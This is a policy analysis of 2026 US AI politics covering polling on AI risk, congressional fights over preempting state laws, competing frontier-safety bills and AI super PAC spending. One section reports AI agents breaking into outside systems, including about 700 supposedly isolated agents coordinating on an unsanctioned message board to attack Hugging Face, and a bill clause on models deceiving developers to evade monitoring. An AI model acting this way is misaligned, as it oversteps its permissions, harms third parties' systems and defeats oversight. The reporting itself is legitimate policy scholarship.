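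| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency; fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board, lawsuits by the attorney general | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

Supporters led by 37 points in the September poll and trailed by 18 in August. A change of opinion doesn't explain the gap well, because AIPI polls reported by The American Prospect found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month. Bold Decision's August poll question did not mention safety. Just before it, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would make small startups pay large fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", although the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chamber told The American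 Prospect that the wording came from the bill.

AIPI's July wording was fairer but still favored its side. Few people oppose "safety tests", and the question made liability depend on a failure to take precautions, which sounds like fault. The version written with Ball is the best of the three because a critic approved it, and the result hardly changed. But support was softer than 62% suggests. 54% agreed with the supporters when the poll gave each side's arguments at more length, and 48% did when it named prominent people on each side.

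The two polls also produced different results on whether states should act, but they asked different questions, and a voter could consistently give the more common answer to both. Bold Decision asked whether federal or state government was the best place for AI policy, and 51% chose federal against 25% for state. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47% wanted the state to lead, while 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

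Most voters had probably never read SB 1047, so they had to judge it by a pollster's description. Legislators learn from such polls that people like safety precautions and dislike bureaucrats, but they don't learn whether anyone will remember the vote. Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the joint poll.

### How catastrophe ranks among other worries

Americans had become more negative about AI by 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly four in ten said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved in the previous two years and that they had since worsened most among young adults. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys in November 2026 and found this result in all of them. Their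 agreement is stronger evidence than any single poll because the surveys worded their questions differently.

Fear of catastrophe is also widespread. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll included in Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can sincerely worry about extinction but worry more about other problems, so the poll doesn't show that 73% of voters would choose a candidate for that reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

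Jobs are a more common worry. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the Bentley-Gallup survey found that nearly eight in ten did. Concerns about electricity can rank even higher. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a *Politico* poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

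The same poll found that 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data center added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten respondents opposed data centers near their communities. The post also reports that more than 800 local groups in 49 states are organizing against data centers, and that opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026.

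Safety advocates would like allies this energetic, but the local groups have different goals. They mostly object to noise, water use and power bills, and they can win by persuading a county to refuse a permit. The developer can then build elsewhere and train the same model. The data-center measures on ballots in November 2026 are also poor evidence of what voters think about licensing or audits, because a voter may reject a data center over its electricity use and have no opinion on biological weapons.

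Harm to children might be a better way to build support for rules on catastrophic risks, because it also concerns how companies design and test their models. But a ban on companion chatbots for minors would do nothing about a model that can carry out cyberattacks, so a campaign that wins attention by warning about harm to children would still have to persuade legislators to write rules about other harms.

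### When agents broke into real systems

Until 2026, people who warned about loss of control had to rely mostly on arguments and laboratory tests. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

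The opinion research firm Engagious was testing messages on AI risk that summer using dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to record their reactions as they listen. It held sessions for conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July, using a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the next sessions, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in.

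Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Listeners who might earlier have dismissed the dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible, and many were horrified. But the firm had also made other changes to the script, which now openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The sessions had no control group and the published summary gives no scores, so the comparison suggests that a real event persuades people better than a chief executive's prediction, but doesn't show by how much.

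In the first round of these sessions, people supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures much better than "more regulation" in general. A campaign for a transparency law may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world.

Most participants also had not heard of the break-in until Engagious told them about it. National polls are consistent with this. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll published in October, after the break-ins, found 64%. The questions were not identical, so the polls could have missed a small rise, but there was clearly no surge. The break-in could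 not change the minds of the many people who had not heard of it, and majorities of both parties already thought AI was advancing too quickly in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), whose poll ended on 1 June.

### What changed in Congress

Legislators and their staff follow AI news more closely than most voters, so the incidents may have affected them more. The bills did change after the Great American AI Act draft in June. In early December, Congress had three proposals that would let the government stop a dangerous model and would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered.

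Political scientists call a shock of this kind a focusing event. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017 after viewing material about self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign helped turn a debate about harmful posts into one about how companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, covers far more than self-harm. The post also discusses Covid-19, a much larger shock that led to less lasting reform than many people expected.

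The order of events in 2026 doesn't prove that the break-ins caused the new bills. Before the break-ins, Illinois legislators had already passed their audit requirement, and the White House had considered vetting new models in May, after developers disclosed that spring what their latest models could do. Those disclosures may have mattered as much as the break-ins. Campaign spending by the industry and its critics in the November elections gave politicians another reason to pay attention. OpenAI's request in August for stricter rules in California, which may have been a response to the break-in, also made it safer for legislators to propose them.

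Direct persuasion is another possible cause. According to the forum post, ControlAI, a British campaign group, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than 100 members of Parliament to back AI safety measures publicly. If so, a message that does badly with the public can work well on politicians, who have more time to hear the argument and can be asked for something specific. But Britain's AI bill has stalled, so a public statement of support may require very little of a politician.

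The best available comparison is between the two versions of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, because only the later one lets the federal government block models. The break-ins may have prompted that change, but Trahan had also lost her Republican co-author by then. With no co-author to satisfy, she might have added this power even if no agent had left its test.

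## Alliances in Congress and the fight over state laws

Safety advocates, child-safety groups, unions, state officials and populist conservatives want different things from AI policy, but they all opposed overriding state AI laws each time Congress considered it. Nearly all of them had won something in a state legislature, or hoped to, while Congress had passed very little.

### What each group had to lose

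Safety advocates had frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and expected later state laws to be stricter. Child-safety groups had laws on chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. Unions and consumer organizations cared more about state rules on automated decisions, which can affect who gets a job or a loan. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their own authority.

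Populist conservatives had the most complicated position, because Trump supported preemption. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Trump's views on AI as Republican orthodoxy in practice, despite objections from Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley. State laws gave populists a way to restrain technology companies that had influence with the president.

An alliance like this is good at blocking bills. A union can lobby Democrats about jobs while a family organization lobbies Republicans about children, and neither has to endorse the other's argument. Writing a law together is harder because the members have to decide whose concerns take priority.

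### Three attempts that offered little in return

The 2025 budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have overridden all state AI laws except generally applicable ones and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

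That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a measure's supporters gain little from voting for it on the record once it has clearly lost. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted with the majority, but within months he and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were promoting preemption again.

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 8 December 2025, Axios reported that Congress had rejected preemption twice. Both times, supporters had tried to add it to a large bill that Congress was anxious to pass for other reasons, which suggests they doubted it would pass alone.

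Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on 11 December to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the order barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

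None of this divided the alliance. Neither the moratorium nor the executive order included federal rules on catastrophic risk, so safety advocates had no reason to abandon their allies.

### The June 2026 bargain

The Great American AI Act draft did offer them something. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Lori Trahan agreed to accept it after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities to carry out and defend against cyberattacks.

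Their draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the regulator of AI auditors. The draft also let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for the safety documents developers publish. Roll Call reported penalties of up to $1 million a day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

In exchange, the draft suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

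The number of other state laws preempted would depend on how courts read the phrase "specifically regulating". No existing preemption law uses it, so Bullock compared it with similar phrases in other statutes. Courts have usually looked at what a state law does, even if the legislature has described it differently. For example, federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses".

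By the same reasoning, the draft might also have overridden some laws on chatbots. The table gives Bullock's predictions.

| State measure | Subject | Would the June draft override it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Yes |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly |
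| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Almost certainly; Trahan's office agreed |
| Colorado's SB 189 | A milder replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly |
| Some California privacy regulations | Automated decisions | Almost certainly |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Children's use of chatbots | Uncertain |

Most of these measures matter more to the alliance's other members than to safety advocates. The draft included a federal replacement for the safety advocates' laws but almost nothing to replace those of child-safety groups.

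### Who objected, and why

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, began an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against preemption earlier that week, before the text was released. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called the draft a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from addressing new harms while the technology was changing quickly.

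Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected the trade, saying states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

Tech Times reported that labor and consumer groups objected to losing state protections for three years. The draft's 60 days' notice of mass layoffs was a poor substitute for protections such as a state rule on how an employer's software screens applicants.

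The draft had six sponsors, three from each party, and met resistance in both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

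### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that Congress should not pass it as written.

He argues for the framework because AI could create serious national security risks within ten years, or even two. If it does, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it has far more money and expertise than any state. An agency can't acquire that expertise in a few months, so he thinks Congress should start building one before an emergency.

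He also thought the federal duties would achieve more than similar state ones. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and follow best practices, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define those terms. CAISI, by contrast, could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license. On transparency, he cited xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework, whereas the Commerce Department could demand a better one.

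The draft had gaps even on these subjects. It protected whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger when no law had been broken. It penalized a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but did not clearly require the developer to fix the problems the auditor found. Trahan's office indicated it might correct both gaps.

Bullock thought preemption was too much to concede because it would block future state laws. He expected AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Congress might never replace the blocked laws, and he worried that an inadequate framework would stay in place "indefinitely". That word seems too strong for a ban that would expire after three years, although three years is a long time in AI and Congress could extend the ban.

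The draft's preemption would also bind the states whether or not the federal regulator did its job, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock acknowledged this problem but thought the legal powers were still worth having because a later official might use them.

He proposed a one-for-one trade in which Congress would override only state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. He predicted that the overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stay neutral. He also criticized people who rejected the whole approach. If Congress did nothing, he wrote, the executive branch would deal with frontier AI case by case under laws meant for other purposes.

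### Were safety groups defending their allies' laws?

Steinhauser's statement fits the view that safety groups in June turned down a good deal on catastrophic risk for the sake of their allies. He praised the parts of the draft that concerned his own group's main subject, then cited child safety and consumer protection. Bullock's statement doesn't fit this view, because he cared about future frontier laws, which are a safety advocate's own concern.

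The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, provides a partial test. It kept the frontier provisions of the June draft but narrowed the preemption. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules on children's chatbots or hiring software would have been much less likely to be preempted, but safety advocates would still have lost the chance to win stricter state laws on three of their main concerns.

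Several of them welcomed it. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, and Bullock, who called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. If they had mainly feared losing future state laws on frontier safety, they would probably have been less pleased. This suggests that much of their objection to the June draft was to the breadth of its preemption, which mostly threatened other groups' laws.

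But the July bill had improved in other ways too:

- Developers had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- Developers also had to report a model that deceived them to evade monitoring, which the June draft had left off its list of incidents.
- The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one in use only inside the company, as the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes.

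The emergency power was therefore in the bill while Obernolte was still its co-author. Supporters may have responded to these additions as much as to the narrower preemption.

Trahan's office also chose whom to quote, and its list includes no union or consumer organization. It omits Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, the two safety groups that had criticized the June draft most prominently. Safety groups disagreed about what they would concede. AVERI, the auditing group, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

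Even a group that cares only about catastrophic risk can have good reason to defend an ally's law. Safety advocates are few, and they needed help from child-safety groups and conservatives to defeat preemption in 2025. If they had accepted the June draft, those allies would have had little reason to help them again. The drawback of refusing was that Congress still had no frontier law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

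The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also had weaknesses. It defined acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. The bill's main duties applied to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. Only those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue needed a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. Regulators could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

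### The case for one national rulebook

The industry's best argument against state laws is that a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, and training another for each state would be expensive. If California requires a change in training, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they never voted for a California legislator. On each subject, the state with the strictest law could in effect set national policy.

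People outside the companies share this concern. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both of Trahan and Obernolte's proposals, praised the July bill for setting uniform standards in place of fifty sets of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Bullock's argument about federal expertise also supports a national regulator, although he opposed the June draft's preemption.

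Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion (about 94%) is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA made its own assumptions about this.

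Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because only California and New York enacted frontier safety laws that year, and New York's largely copied California's. Many of the other laws concern how people use AI, which the June draft would mostly have left to the states.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. Illinois has already added audits that California and New York do not require, and other states might add different audits or a ban on dangerous releases. CCIA has not managed to stop such laws one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, SB 5, but he signed it.

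A federal law that set only minimum standards would not give developers the uniform rules they wanted, because they would still have to obey any stricter state laws.

### What the alliance agreed on in September

Senators were working on their own bill by late summer. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce it within a week. Six days later, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, made three demands:

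1. The government, and not AI companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, with mandatory audits and tests before companies use the models internally or release them.
3. Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

The signatories included groups concerned with human extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They also included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's group Common Sense Media, the democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

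All of them signed the letter, which said that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as its reasons. This went beyond defending state laws and was a notable statement for a consumer organization to sign. Safety advocates had gained their allies' support for binding frontier rules, with a commitment that those rules would not override the state laws their allies were defending.

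The letter offered the allies less on substance. It mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only among "other important measures" that deserved attention, outside the minimum that the signatories expected, and it did not mention jobs. No union signed it, and neither did Bannon or Hawley. The unions may have preferred to lobby separately, but the letter gave them little reason to sign apart from its defense of state powers.

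It also made another bargain like the one in June harder to reach. Steinhauser had said then that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, which left room for a deal if the federal rules were strong enough. In September, his organization signed the letter asking Congress to preserve the states' right to add rules, however strong the federal ones were.

### How the White House changed course

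The Trump administration began by dismantling federal AI safety policy. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order asking developers to evaluate their models' safety and report on those with possible military uses. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won "by building", not by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic effort to undo Biden's work.

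Mythos made that position harder to hold. It linked frontier safety to cyberattacks, a danger that national security agencies already took seriously. Bullock observed that some Cabinet members showed more concern about AI risks after Anthropic's announcement, though Lutnick did not do so publicly. Axios' sources said the leading labs wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer networks.

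Trump's supporters disagreed about AI policy. In May he dropped a planned executive order on AI after David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, relayed the industry's objections, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. The article described three warring factions. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's movement favored regulating AI.

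The industry's success was brief. In early June, Trump signed an order that put the National Security Agency in charge of voluntary tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. By July the administration had also used export controls and informal requests to limit access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 29 September, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In early December the SI Force, the White House task force carrying out the accord, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They must also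 form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Populists who distrusted the companies and officials who worried about cyberattacks had both pressed for more oversight. The companies probably preferred an agreement to another sudden export ban, and Trump could announce an agreement without asking Congress for anything. These motives make the accord easy to understand, but they do not show who proposed it.

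The accord is faster than any of the laws. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the accord's deadline. But a company can break a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, and the September letter had already objected that such commitments go only as far as companies allow. A voluntary agreement also cannot override a state law, so the accord did not settle the dispute over preemption.

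### Three bills with a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day, and Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
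|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Department, with CAISI setting many of the limits |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Release requires approval | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
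| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each release | Yes |
| Liability | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the September letter asked for. The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for a floor but not the demand for government-set standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. The MONITOR Act would, in their view, formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Developers might prefer a license with published rules to one that depends on private talks with officials, even if they would rather have neither.

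The most practical difference is who does the testing. Government evaluators do not depend on developers for their fees, but the government would have to recruit enough people who understand frontier models. Private verifiers could start with staff from existing evaluation groups, but would need close supervision to stay independent. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by revoking a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

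The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill had directly addressed such research. The sponsors describe the rest of the bill in more conventional terms, with Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office stressing civil penalties, due process and an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

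All three bills give the alliance what it wanted on state laws, but this makes them harder to pass. Preemption was the main thing the industry and many Republicans stood to gain from a federal AI law. Without it, a senator who dislikes regulation has few reasons to vote for one. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. The bipartisan Senate bill expected in September had not appeared by early December.

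Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which may help pass a floor bill there, meaning one that sets federal minimum rules and leaves stronger state laws in place. Trump could still veto it. Fear of another serious incident might persuade more Republicans to vote for safety rules without preemption. Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte, who spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state laws and would now have to support a floor bill instead.

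## Election spending by AI companies and safety advocates

While Congress argued over state AI laws, two rival networks of donors spent money on the 2026 congressional elections. Both worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, using federal filings up to 3 November 2026.

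### A method from the cryptocurrency industry

The AI donors copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that became a major force in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and supporting allies or potential allies in both parties. In 2024 crypto committees spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. They also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate races.

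Fairshake quickly took credit for Brown's defeat. A loss like that can influence even legislators the fund never spends money on, if they believe the money caused it. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending, although the order of events doesn't prove that.

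*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns from 2026 and found that many did not mention AI. One network, Leading the Future, funded an ad saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Its rival, Public First, also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the Gober ad cost about $372,000 to air, and its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his victory is almost no evidence of what Texans think of AI regulation.

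### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The two founders gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). CNBC also lists as donors Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; and the AI company Perplexity. Neither list includes OpenAI itself.

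The network passes most of its election money to two other super PACs. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones.

Leading the Future's announced totals are higher than those in news reports based on filings. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the group's total at more than $75 million. The larger figure may include pledges, or gifts to affiliates that do not report to the Federal Election Commission.

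Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws and that it supported New York's RAISE Act as finally signed. Brad Carson, who leads Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation, said preemption of state laws would be natural once Washington had a "comprehensive federal approach". Both networks could therefore accept a national law, but they disagree about how strict it must be to replace state laws.

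### What Anthropic gave, and what its executives gave

The second network centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. At the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The filings that Koltai examined show about $24 million going from the nonprofit to the three super PACs, so it had put far less into campaigns than it had raised.

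Anthropic is its best-known donor. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to promote AI safeguards and public education, without mentioning any limit on election spending. Many people assumed the money would pay for campaigns until April, when Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated the limit in full. Both gifts may fund only public education and policy work, not efforts to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

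Anthropic may have had a legal reason for this limit. In July 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and federal contractors cannot contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees, as the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* explains.

People who work at Anthropic can give their own money to campaigns, and several did.

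| Donor | Recipient | Amount | May it pay for election campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Dario Amodei, May 2026 | Public First PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First PAC | More than $2 million | Yes |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC, the company's own committee | Up to $5,000 each per year | Yes, including gifts to candidates |

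Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* gives the figures for the five employees, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) gives those for AnthroPAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy. Jobs and Democracy was then spending heavily to elect Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act. Anthropic's executives therefore helped pay for the effort to elect Bores, but the company's own gifts could not have gone toward it.

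Anthropic may still have helped indirectly. If it pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action does not publish enough about its finances for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

The two networks conceal different information. The public knows who gave Leading the Future most of its money but not which firms made its ads. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC about Think Big and American Mission, the network's two main super PACs. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission reported paying 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to Summit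 Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began.

The complaint alleges that these are shell companies and that the super PACs broke the law by not reporting the real vendors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the sum had passed $30 million by late October. The watchdog suggests that advertising firms may have wanted to avoid publicity, or feared that working for both parties would lose them clients in one. NOTUS reported in May that the FEC had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open an investigation or impose a penalty.

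Anthropic chose to disclose its gifts to Public First, but the nonprofit has not named most of its other donors. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. Hidden donors are the more serious gap for anyone judging a network's motives.

### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. The network opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy had spent an initial $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

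Published totals for the race differ because some include only the two networks and others include every AI-focused committee. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) uses a tracker based on federal filings, and most of this table comes from that tracker.

| Spending on the Bores race | Amount |
|---|---|
| Against Bores: Leading the Future | About $8.1 million |
| For Bores: Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | About $13 million |
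| For Bores: other AI-focused committees | About $6 million |
| Total for the two networks | $21.3 million |
| Total for all AI-focused committees | About $27 million |

Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First, which is hard to match with the other figures and may include another committee's spending.

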